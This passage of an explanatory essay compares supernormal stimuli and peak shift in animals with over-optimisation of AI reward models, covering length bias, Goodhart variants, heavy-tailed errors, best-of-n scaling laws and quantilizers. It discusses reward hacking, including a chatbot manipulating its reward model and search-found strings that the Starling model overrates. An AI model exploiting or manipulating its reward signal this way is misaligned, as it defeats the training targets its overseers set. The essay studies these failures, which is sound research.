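The psychologist Deirdre Barrett applied the idea to modern life in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. She writes in The Scientist's *Supernormal stimuli* that human instincts for food, sex and territory developed under older conditions, and that people now respond to exaggerated versions of these things much as Tinbergen's animals did. In one of her animal examples, researchers fitted runt male chickadees with pointed caps that imitated the high crests of the largest and healthiest males, and females then preferred them to fitter males without caps. Her human examples include junk food, pornography, television and modern warfare.

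Physical attractiveness is the human example closest to the animal experiments, because researchers can alter one feature and ask people to choose. In a cross-cultural study by Doyle and Pazhoohi, people found surgically augmented breasts more attractive than natural ones, regardless of size. Costa and Corazza measured 776 painted portraits and found larger, rounder eyes and fuller lips than in photographs of people of the same sex and age. Art students also enlarged these features in self-portraits. The evidence from art is less direct because it measures what artists draw, and a painter may enlarge the eyes out of habit or convention.

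The animal studies of taste support the comparison for food, because sweetness without energy still made animals eat more. But a candy bar differs from wild foods in price, packaging and availability as well as sweetness and fat, so the fact that people eat too many doesn't by itself show that exaggeration is the cause.

Television and war are analogies to the animal cases. Barrett plausibly treats television as an exaggerated source of laughter, smiling faces and other social cues, but viewers also follow plots and want news. Experimenters also lack a natural stimulus to compare with television, whereas Tinbergen could compare a gull's head with an exaggerated rod. War is even harder to treat as a superstimulus, because governments start wars for many reasons and soldiers may fight under orders.

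## Peak shift: how learning a contrast moves the preferred stimulus

Nobody saw how gull chicks and jewel beetles developed their preferences. With a laboratory pigeon, the experimenter chooses which stimulus brings food and can then test whether the bird responds most to that one. If the bird has also learned to ignore a similar stimulus that brings no food, its strongest response often shifts past the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one. Psychologists call this *peak shift*.

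### Hanson's pigeons

In 1959, H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a disc lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres (nm). A control group saw only this light during training. Four other groups also saw a second light that never brought food, and learned not to peck at it. Its wavelength was 555, 560, 570 or 590 nm, depending on the group. Hanson then showed all the birds a range of wavelengths and counted their pecks. A plot of such counts, called a *generalisation gradient*, shows how far a response learned with one stimulus spreads to others.

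The control birds pecked most at 550 nm and less at wavelengths further from it. The birds that had learned to ignore 590 nm pecked most at around 540 nm, according to the textbook chapter *Attention & Categorization*. The peak shifted in the other three groups too. Ghirlanda and Enquist, who replot Hanson's data in *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, point out that the peak moved further the closer the unrewarded light was to 550 nm. So these pigeons preferred a light that had never earned them food to the one that had. They also pecked more at their new peak than the control birds did at 550 nm, an increase called *behavioural contrast*.

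The stimulus that draws the weakest response can shift as well. In 1965, Guttman first rewarded pigeons for pecking at 19 wavelengths between 510 and 600 nm, so that they pecked at all of them. He then rewarded only one of two neighbouring wavelengths, 550 and 560 nm. The birds came to peck least at a wavelength on the side of the unrewarded one away from the rewarded one.

Other researchers have replicated peak shift many times, but the effect isn't always large. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) reports an experiment in which bumblebees visited a novel stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself.

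### Spence's subtraction

In 1937, more than twenty years before Hanson's experiment, Kenneth Spence published a model that predicts peak shift. He wanted to explain a result of Wolfgang Köhler's. Köhler had trained birds and chimpanzees to choose the brighter of two stimuli. When he then offered them the rewarded stimulus and a still brighter one, they chose the brighter one. Köhler concluded that they had learned a relation, "brighter", rather than a particular brightness. Spence showed that an animal could make the same choice without learning any relation.

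In his model, reward builds up a tendency to respond, which is strongest at the rewarded stimulus and spreads to similar ones. Unrewarded responses build up an inhibition that spreads in the same way around the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's net response to any stimulus is the tendency to respond minus the inhibition.

Suppose both curves are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with a standard deviation of 20 nm. Excitation has a height of 1 at 550 nm, and inhibition has a height of 0.5 at 560 nm. At wavelength λ, the net response is

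*N*(λ) = e^(−(λ − 550)²/800) − 0.5 · e^(−(λ − 560)²/800)

where 800 is twice the square of 20. Some values are:

| Wavelength (nm) | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.325 | 0.068 | 0.257 |
| 540 | 0.882 | 0.303 | 0.579 |
| 544 | 0.956 | 0.363 | 0.593 |
| 550 | 1.000 | 0.441 | 0.559 |
| 560 | 0.882 | 0.500 | 0.382 |

The excitation curve peaks at 550 nm, so it is level there, while the inhibition curve is still rising towards its peak at 560 nm. A small step towards shorter wavelengths barely reduces excitation but noticeably reduces inhibition, so the net response rises. It stops rising where the two slopes are equal, which happens where (λ − 550) times the excitation equals (λ − 560) times the inhibition. Solving this numerically gives a peak at about 543.9 nm.

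Stronger inhibition moves the peak further. If inhibition is as strong as excitation, the peak is near 535 nm. If the unrewarded light is at 590 nm and inhibition stays at 0.5, the peak is only about 2 nm from the rewarded light. But the model doesn't always reproduce Hanson's ordering. With inhibition fixed at 0.5, an unrewarded light at 555 nm gives a smaller shift than one at 560 nm. The closest pair gives the largest shift only if inhibition is nearly as strong as excitation, or grows as the two lights become harder to tell apart.

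Several further predictions have found support. If inhibition causes the shift, an animal that never makes an unrewarded response should not show one. Herbert Terrace trained pigeons by introducing the unrewarded light so faintly and gradually that they hardly ever pecked at it. *Attention & Categorization* reports that he found no peak shift, but *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes one after this kind of training. Pigeons that learned a discrimination under a tranquilliser, which presumably made the unrewarded trials less frustrating, also showed no shift. Inhibition from unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one should cancel out and leave the peak where it was. *When time matters*, a 2026 study of conditioning, cites an experiment with people that found no shift under those conditions.

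A more serious problem is that the subtraction predicts the wrong height for the new peak, although it gets the direction of the shift right. Inhibition can only subtract, so the net response can never exceed the excitation, which is at most 1. In the worked example, the new peak reaches only 0.593. An animal that has learned the contrast should therefore respond less at its peak than one trained on the rewarded light alone, but Hanson's contrast-trained birds responded more.

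The model has also fitted poorly in ants. *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants* reports that adding an excitatory and an inhibitory Gaussian only partly reproduced the ants' responses to odours.

### Peak shift as a decision under uncertainty

*Signal detection theory* explains the shift differently, by treating the animal as deciding with noisy senses. A 550 nm light sometimes looks to a pigeon like the unrewarded 555 nm light, so the bird can't be sure which it is seeing. A 540 nm light is much less likely to be the unrewarded one, so the bird pecks at it more. If the two training lights produce bell-shaped spreads of sensation of equal width, the logarithm of the odds that a light is the rewarded one rises linearly with its distance from the unrewarded one.

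Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj developed this account in 2005 using bumblebees and artificial flowers. When they changed how common, how variable in colour and how rewarding the flowers were, the bees came to prefer novel colours they were less likely to confuse with the poorer flowers.

The theory also suggests an explanation for the height of the shifted peak. In *Generalization and Decision Theory*, a dissertation from the 1970s, Collins recorded the intervals between pigeons' pecks as well as the total number. When a test light lay between the two training lights, the birds switched between the patterns they had learned for each light rather than pecking at an intermediate speed. At a shifted peak they pecked in the usual pattern for the rewarded light, but for more of the time. Control birds don't peck constantly at 550 nm, so a bird that has learned the contrast can peck more than they do.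 Collins found the evidence that this explains behavioural contrast somewhat equivocal.

But a straight line would keep rising, whereas Hanson's birds pecked less at wavelengths far below 540 nm. The decision account needs another reason why a bird would stop treating a very unfamiliar colour as the rewarded one.

People show both patterns. In *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules*, Lee and Livesey (2018) taught volunteers to sort pictures of nine coloured circles into two categories, one with slightly bluer and larger circles than the other. They told each volunteer to attend to either colour or size. One group could use a rule such as "bluer means category 1" on every test picture, and its accuracy kept rising as the pictures became more extreme. The other group could use the rule on only half of the pictures, and its accuracy peaked just beyond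 the training examples and then fell. Lee and Livesey think people go back to judging by similarity when a rule becomes unreliable. So a learner's preference can peak near its training examples or keep increasing beyond them, depending on what it learned from those examples.

### Where a response peaks and where it keeps rising

A third explanation comes from simple neural networks. In the 1990s Enquist and Anthony Arak trained networks to recognise a pattern and found that they often responded more strongly to exaggerated versions of it. *The Geometry of Stimulus Control* reduces the idea to a short calculation, and Ghirlanda and Enquist found that it agreed with their network simulations.

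They describe a stimulus *s* by how strongly it activates each receptor cell in a sense organ. The *overlap* of two stimuli is the sum, over all the cells, of one activation multiplied by the other, written *a* · *b*. If *s*₊ is the rewarded stimulus and *s*₋ the unrewarded one, their index of response is

*d*(*s*) = *s* · *s*₊ − *s* · *s*₋

Now take the straight line of stimuli that runs from *s*₋ through *s*₊ and beyond. Let *k* be the position on the line, with *k* = 0 at the unrewarded stimulus and *k* = 1 at the rewarded one. The index works out as

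*d* = *k* · ‖*s*₊ − *s*₋‖² + a constant

The squared distance is positive whenever the two stimuli differ, so the index rises steadily with *k*. The response keeps increasing past the rewarded stimulus at *k* = 1 until the receptors reach their maximum activity.

Making a sound louder or quieter moves it along such a line, because a louder sound activates the same cells more strongly. In a 1975 experiment, one group of rats earned a reward for responding to noise at 87 decibels but not at 78, and another group had the opposite training. Both groups responded more strongly the further the noise moved in the direction from the unrewarded level to the rewarded one. The second group therefore responded more strongly to quieter noise, so loudness alone can't explain the result.

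Size seems to work similarly. *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat* reports that rats trained with a black panel 50 centimetres long responded more strongly to one 100 centimetres long.

Changing the wavelength, by contrast, makes some receptors more active and others less, while the total stays roughly the same. As the wavelength changes, the pattern of activation follows a curve that eventually bends away from the favoured direction, so the index rises to a peak and then falls. When an unrewarded stimulus is close to the rewarded one, the peak lies on the far side of the rewarded stimulus, as it did for Hanson's pigeons.

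*A century of generalization* (Ghirlanda and Enquist, 2003) reviewed experiments on many kinds of animals and found both patterns. When a change rearranges a fixed amount of stimulation, the peak stays near the familiar stimuli and isn't much higher than the response to them. When a change adds stimulation, the response often keeps climbing, and some novel stimuli draw a much stronger response than any familiar one. Another failing of Spence's model is that its bell-shaped curves can't produce this second pattern.

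The difference matters for the argument from sucralose, which depends on how far an agent's favourite option lies from anything in its training. A pigeon's favourite colour moved by about 10 nm. On a dimension such as loudness or size, the favourite may be the most extreme option available, so it will move whenever a more extreme one appears. However, the calculation ranks stimuli without predicting how often an animal will respond to them, so it doesn't explain behavioural contrast. It also doesn't explain why pigeons trained with tilted lines show the usual peaked gradient, since lines at different angles activate mostly different receptors.

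### How much of the animal evidence this explains

The clearest examples of peak shift outside the laboratory come from learned preferences. Young zebra finches learn what each sex looks like from their parents. According to Ghirlanda and Enquist, adult males prefer a beak colour that differs from their father's even more than their mother's does. The mother acts as the rewarded stimulus and the father as the contrast.

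Most of the preferences that made supernormal stimuli famous are inherited. The newly hatched gull chicks, for example, had not learned to tell a parent's bill from anything else. *A century of generalization* nevertheless finds the same patterns in inherited and learned responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. Natural selection could supply the contrast, since birds that mistook other objects for eggs or parents left fewer offspring. On this view, ringed plovers prefer white eggs with black spots because they evolved to distinguish speckled eggs from brown-grey sand, and stronger speckling looks less like sand.

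Ghirlanda and Enquist call that explanation provisional because the original experimenters tested only one kind of artificial egg. It is also weak because a biologist studying an inherited preference usually has to guess what the animal's ancestors needed to avoid, often after seeing which way the preference goes. Hanson chose the unrewarded light himself, so he could predict which way the peak would move. Staddon's explanation, that selection never acted against responses to stimuli that never occurred, predicts many of the same exaggerated preferences without relying on any particular contrast. Peak shift is therefore a well-tested mechanism for learned preferences and a plausible analogy for inherited ones.

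A learner can extrapolate like this from very little experience. In a 1972 experiment, researchers hatched and raised chicks under either white light or sodium lamps, which give off light of a single wavelength, 589 nm. They then rewarded pecks at 590 nm but not at 580 nm. The two groups showed equal peak shifts, according to the abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club, even though the chicks raised under sodium light had never seen the colours they now pecked at most.

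### Reward models also learn from contrasts

Each example that a reward model learns from is a contrast between a chosen answer and a rejected one. To turn such choices into scores, developers usually use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x*, a chosen answer *y*_w and a rejected answer *y*_l, RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives it as

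P(*y*_w preferred to *y*_l) = e^*r*(*x*, *y*_w) / (e^*r*(*x*, *y*_w) + e^*r*(*x*, *y*_l))

where *r* is the score. Dividing through by the top line shows that only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 gives the chosen answer a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data more probable, which it does by widening the gaps. The formula never requires the network to learn how good an answer is by itself, or how much of a good feature is enough.

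In the simplest reward model, the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Write the features as a list φ and the weights as a list *w*, so that *r* = *w* · φ. If the weights start at zero and the model trains on one pair, every step of gradient descent adds a positive multiple of φ_w − φ_l to the weights. They end up as *c*(φ_w − φ_l) for some positive number *c*. For answers on the line from the rejected one through the chosen one, again with position *k*, the score is

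*r* = *k* · *c* · ‖φ_w − φ_l‖² + a constant

Apart from the factor *c*, this is Ghirlanda and Enquist's formula for the animal. The chosen answer is at *k* = 1, and an answer at *k* = 5 scores higher. With many pairs, the weights become a sum of such differences, but the score still rises without limit in the direction the weights define.

Suppose the only features are correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words. The chosen answer is correct and 300 words long, and the rejected one is wrong and 200 words long. The two answers differ by 1 on each feature, so the model gives both features the same weight, *c*. The chosen answer scores 4*c* and the rejected one 2*c*, but a wrong answer of 500 words scores 5*c*, more than either. In the terms used for sucralose and the candy bar, this top-scoring answer is both exaggerated in length and decoupled from what the rater wanted. More pairs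 would help if they included long wrong answers that raters had rejected, because those would lower the weight on length.

Real reward models are deep networks, and their features don't have to change linearly with answer length. A network can learn that length helps up to a point and then hurts, if raters rejected enough answers for being too long. Together with answers rejected for being too short, these act like unrewarded stimuli on both sides of the rewarded one. Whether a reward model's preference peaks or keeps rising with length therefore has to be measured.

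### The preference for longer answers

Answer length is the best-studied case. Chatbots' answers grow longer during training against a reward model, and earlier researchers had mostly attributed this to a quirk of the training algorithm. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) compared models before and after this training on three datasets and found that greater length accounted for a surprisingly large share of the gain in reward. On two of the datasets, the gain disappeared when the comparison covered only answers of similar length.

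The preference for longer answers starts in the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the chosen ones, and cites work showing that training greatly amplifies even a slight skew. One would expect this if a small difference between chosen and rejected answers sets a direction and the chatbot then moves along it, an instance of what researchers call over-optimisation.

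Similar growth occurs when developers replace the learned reward model with a written checklist. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites one study in which criteria that rewarded including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria but did no better on criteria that rewarded leaving something out. Such a checklist therefore rewards a chatbot mostly for adding material.

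Some of the preference for longer answers is reasonable, because they often contain more information. To separate length from content, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated individual features and compared the choices of reward models and language-model judges with those of people. The models preferred the more verbose answer 60.1 per cent of the time and the more structured one, with features such as lists, 89.5 per cent. Across all the features tested, including vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models and −0.12 with those of people. People may choose longer answers in ordinary comparisons for the information in the extra words, and like them less when the words add nothing.

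A 60.1 per cent preference is fairly mild. It comes from choices between pairs of answers, which show the direction of the preference but not how far it extends. A closer equivalent of Hanson's experiment would be to score answers much longer than any in the training data and find where the score stops rising.

Reward models also differ in whether they prefer longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on mathematics questions, where a correct answer can be padded without becoming wrong. An older reward model built on the DeBERTa network scored the padded answers, which averaged 477 words, higher, while state-of-the-art models sometimes overcorrected and scored them lower. Developers had known about the preference for length for years, and several groups had published methods for removing it.

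Length and some other features that reward models favour are easy to notice and count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for the number of characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold-type markers. Correcting for one feature can leave the others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that when reward models rely on several correlated features like these, removing one redirects training pressure towards the rest.

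## Why more options can widen the gap between proxy and target

A reward model that overrates long answers does little harm when it chooses between two ordinary answers. It can do more harm when it picks the best of thousands, because it will badly overrate a few of them. On Clearer Thinking, Soares made the same point about drives in general. Whether extra options do harm depends on the kind of errors and how the new options arise.

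### The best of *n* options

Suppose each option has a true value *V*, which measures how well it serves the training target. The agent's drive gives the option a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is an error. The agent sees only the scores of *n* options and picks the option with the highest score. Assume *V* and *X* are independent and standard normal (bell-shaped, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1).

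The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to a high score, so each averages about 1.77 for the chosen option. With a million options, the top score averages 6.88, and true value and error each average 3.44.

The gap between score and true value has nearly doubled, but so has true value. Measured by the training target, the agent with a million options does much better than the agent with 100. It falls short only in comparison with a perfect judge, who would have found an option worth 4.86.

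The two parts don't have to be equally variable. For normal distributions with a mean of 0, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the expected true value of an option with score *u* as

E[*V* | *U* = *u*] = *u* · Var(*V*) / (Var(*V*) + Var(*X*))

If the error has a standard deviation of 3, a tenth of the score is true value on average. The best of a million options then has an average true value of 1.54 and an average error of 13.8. Even with this much error, adding options never lowers the expected true value.

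This is the mildest form of *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described the problem in 1975. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines a worse guide to how much useful work they had done. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. It calls the one in this example *regressional*, because choosing the highest score on any imperfect measure also selects for error.

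*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls regressional Goodhart the easiest type to beat, because an agent that knows how noisy its scores are can discount them. Discounting corrects the agent's expectations, but discounting every score by the same fraction leaves their order unchanged. The agent therefore makes a better choice only if some options have noisier scores than others.

### When the error has heavy tails

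The result changes if extreme errors are more common. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution has a light tail.

An option with a score of 10 could have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the true value and the error are both standard normal, the first combination is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If the error instead follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has heavy tails, the second combination is about 20,000 times as likely as the first, and an extreme score usually comes from an extreme error.

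The table gives the expected true value and error of the top-scoring option in both cases. True value is standard normal throughout.

| Number of options | True value (normal error) | Error (normal) | True value (heavy-tailed error) | Error (heavy-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.16 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 0.03 | 140 |

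With heavy-tailed error, choosing the highest-scoring of ten options is better than having only one, but choosing from a million is hardly better than picking at random, which has an expected true value of 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved a general version of this. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, expected true value returns to its average as the score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, expected true value grows without limit. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* therefore advises against optimising too hard when error is heavy-tailed, but says one can go "full speed ahead" when it is light-tailed.

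True value can have a heavy tail too. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* points out that if true value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores come mostly from excellent options. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and target is decisive. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

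Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models. For one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, the scores for 16,000 chatbot texts were roughly normally distributed. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random word fragments were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so these results favour the harmless case.

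However, the reassuring theorem also requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably false in practice. They give an example in which true value is standard normal and options with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a variance of 4, while all other options have no error at all. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet the highest scores all come from middling options, since only those can have a large error, and true value levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the highest scores favour the best of the middling options.)

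Another commenter in the same discussion objects to writing the score as *V* + *X*, because the sum implies that every score is true value plus some error. If the proxy is badly chosen, even a high score may reflect no true value for some options. The sweetness of sucralose, for example, is not a noisy measure of its energy.

### Three ways an option space can grow

More power can give an agent more draws from the same range of options, access to new kinds of options, or the ability to design options itself. The table above covers only the first case. For example, a forager who walks further finds more fruit of the kinds her ancestors ate, and the sweetest of it is still good food.

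New kinds of options can break the relation between score and true value. Suppose an agent picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 familiar options, where each score is the sum of a true value and an error, both standard normal. Its choice has an expected true value of 2.29. Suppose it then gets 1,000 options of a new kind, which all have a true value of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 3. The highest score averages 4.6 among the familiar options and 9.7 among the new ones, so the agent almost always picks a new option, and the expected true value of its choice falls to about 0. Even with only ten new options, it would pick one of them about half the time.

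Manheim and Garrabrant call it *extremal Goodhart* when selection pushes the agent into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The relation may fail, they say, because the proxy rests on a simplification that was roughly right in the familiar range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve, or because the world works differently outside that range. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be abrupt.

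Sucralose is a new kind of option that a forager could never have found by gathering more berries. It also illustrates *causal* Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's third type, in which someone acts on the measure without affecting the goal. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades without improving their learning. Similarly, adding sucralose makes a drink sweeter without changing its energy content. Sucralose usually separates sweetness from energy without making the sweetness more intense, though, so a drive for sweetness alone wouldn't rank it first.

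An agent that designs its own options can look for whatever scores highest on the proxy. A confectioner does this on a small scale by adjusting a recipe until tasters can't stop eating, and a chemist would do it by designing a sweetener that triggered the gut's sugar sensor as well as tasting sweet. *Goodhart's Curse* uses Yudkowsky's name for the result, which is that optimising a proxy selects the options where the proxy most exceeds true value.

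Design is the hardest case because rarity no longer protects the agent. Kwa and colleagues also searched for strings of word fragments that Starling 7B-alpha would score highly. In 1,000 steps, the search found a string far too unlikely to turn up by sampling. Llama 2-chat, the chatbot they used for comparison, would have produced it with a probability of about 1 in 10^582. The damage was slight, since the string scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's ordinary output. Still, even a large test on sampled outputs is weak evidence of what a search can find.

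The effort needed to raise the score also matters. Suppose a designer has a fixed amount of effort to spend, and raising the score through error takes a tenth as much effort as raising it through true value. The designer will put all its effort into error if neither gets harder with use, but will split its effort between the two if error does get harder. So a designing agent abandons the target completely only when there is an easy way to raise the score that doesn't run out.

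In Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth type, *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. A chatbot that understood its reward model well enough to manipulate it would be an example. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak for this and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones.

### Objectives that leave something out

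*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that can reshape the world but whose objective mentions only some of the things people value. Its main example is a system that recommends online content. Total utility is the sum of four attributes the designers care about: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The example caps the sum of the squares of these attributes at 100 because users' attention and screen space are limited.

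Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, which gives a total utility of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement quality, because these are easier to measure. At first this helps, because both were too low, and utility peaks at 20 when all four attributes reach 5. The system then continues to take resources from diversity and well-being until both reach 0 and the other two reach 7.07. Utility is now 14.1, lower than at the start.

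One of their theorems shows that if people prefer more of every attribute, resources are limited, and the system settles on a final state, then every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. This is because the system could otherwise trade what was left of an omitted attribute for a little more of something it is maximising.

The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the example, they stop at 0 and utility ends only 12 per cent below its starting level. A second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. Roughly, if large gains in one attribute can't keep making up for losses in another, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimisation eventually pushes utility below any given level.

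The philosopher Neth objected in 2026 that the model considers too few kinds of proxy, because an objective might include everything people value and only simplify how the parts fit together. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this objection and show that such a proxy can fail too. In one of their examples, a railway junction has two sets of points and therefore four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rate the fourth, which makes two trains crash, 0. An AI could agree exactly with the first three ratings but rate the crash 1. Although it would be right about three of the four outcomes, it would choose the crash if it had enough power.

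More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, any test that allows disagreement about even one outcome will pass some value function that leads to the worst possible result. The theorem doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a value function. An AI that learned to avoid collisions from many junctions would have to be wrong in a very particular way to prefer this one.

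*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a mistake that seems easier to make, in which a proxy gives a little reward to something that is only useful as a means, much as people enjoy sweetness for its own sake. In its example, the agent gets a large reward for reaching the real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn more. If it stays at the means instead, it gets a smaller reward at every step. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays there permanently, even though the proxy reward for reaching the real goal is far larger.

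### Measurements on reward models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this gap in 2022. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised answers for the smaller models and scored the results with the large model, treating its score as the true one.

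One method was *best-of-n sampling*: a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The researchers measured how far either method had moved the answers from the original model's with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-*n* sampling this is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which comes to about 10 for *n* = 60,000. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true score followed

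*R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The true score rises until *d* = α/2β and then falls. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log *d* replaces the last *d*, and the true score again rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

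Regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't explain a fall in the true score, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails, which should have prevented a fall if errors were independent of true value. They think errors and true value are not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's errors also tend to have features people dislike.

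The pattern doesn't depend on a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's choices, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support, starting from a version of the best-of-*n* problem. A dataset of *M* comparisons covers at most 2*M* answers. The agent has no information about the rest, so it can expect only average value from them. Its gain therefore can't exceed what a perfect judge would get from the best of those 2*M* answers, and that limit grows only as the square root of log *M*. Choosing among more candidates than the data can support brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

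The experiment used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true judge and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on *M* comparisons, where *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each trained model, the researchers recorded the highest true score at any *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest model, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. Log *M* itself explained 99.0 per cent, so the result doesn't settle the exact formula, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons. The pattern persisted when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

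A reward model that does better on accuracy tests isn't necessarily better for training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes experiments with reward models that reason before they give a score. These beat simpler ones on held-out comparisons, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers used them to train another model. Accuracy tests ordinarily use typical answers, so they don't show how well a reward model scores the unusual ones that training searches for.

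In all the experiments with a stand-in judge, the "true" score comes from another model. These experiments therefore measure how far one network departs from another under optimisation, but not how far the judge differs from what people want.

### When more power does no harm

Making a model more capable doesn't always increase over-optimisation. When Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the larger model wrote better answers from the start. But the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was almost the same, and the true score peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. They compared only two sizes, but the result suggests that over-optimisation depends on how hard a system searches for a high score rather than on its general ability.

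The gap can also stay small if the errors are bounded. If no score is wrong by more than *e*, the agent's choice is at most 2*e* worse than the best available option, no matter how many options there are. The bound must also hold for new and designed options, which is hard to establish by testing familiar ones. Having many acceptable outcomes can also limit the gap. Cross and colleagues find that a test can safely tolerate more disagreement when people regard more outcomes as perfect. Drives that weaken once satisfied may have a similar effect.

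An agent can also search less hard. Cross and colleagues recommend *quantilizers*, which Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the top one. In the heavy-tailed example, a random pick from the top 1 per cent has an expected true value of about 0.64, and one from the top 10 per cent about 0.92, compared with 0.03 for the best of a million. But if the error is normal, a pick from the top 1 per cent has an expected true value of only 1.88, compared with 3.44 for the best of a million. Quantilizing therefore sacrifices true value when the proxy is good, and the agent may not know whether its proxy's error is heavy-tailed or normal.

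*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a related result called Goldilocks' Law. Under the paper's assumptions, an extremely capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective does worse than an agent that acts without any information, unless the objective is enormously detailed. An agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than either. The main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. The paper relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters of equal value, but still treats the clusters as unrelated. Human values have much more structure, so an objective could probably be safe with less detail than the theorem requires.

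Developers often limit the search by penalising a chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. This can fail if errors in the reward have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that a chatbot could then earn an arbitrarily high average reward by very occasionally producing an extremely overrated answer, which hardly changes its overall behaviour. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early.

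The remaining remedy is to correct the proxy as the options change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain from the agent's work if they regularly revise its objective. A designer who watched the recommendation system and intervened when all four attributes reached 5 would keep the full utility of 20. Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining the reward model *k* times on fresh judgements would raise the final true score by β*d* log *k*, so each further round adds less. People also have to recognise that a badly overrated option is bad and revise the objective before the agent acts on it.

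## Images built to excite a neural network

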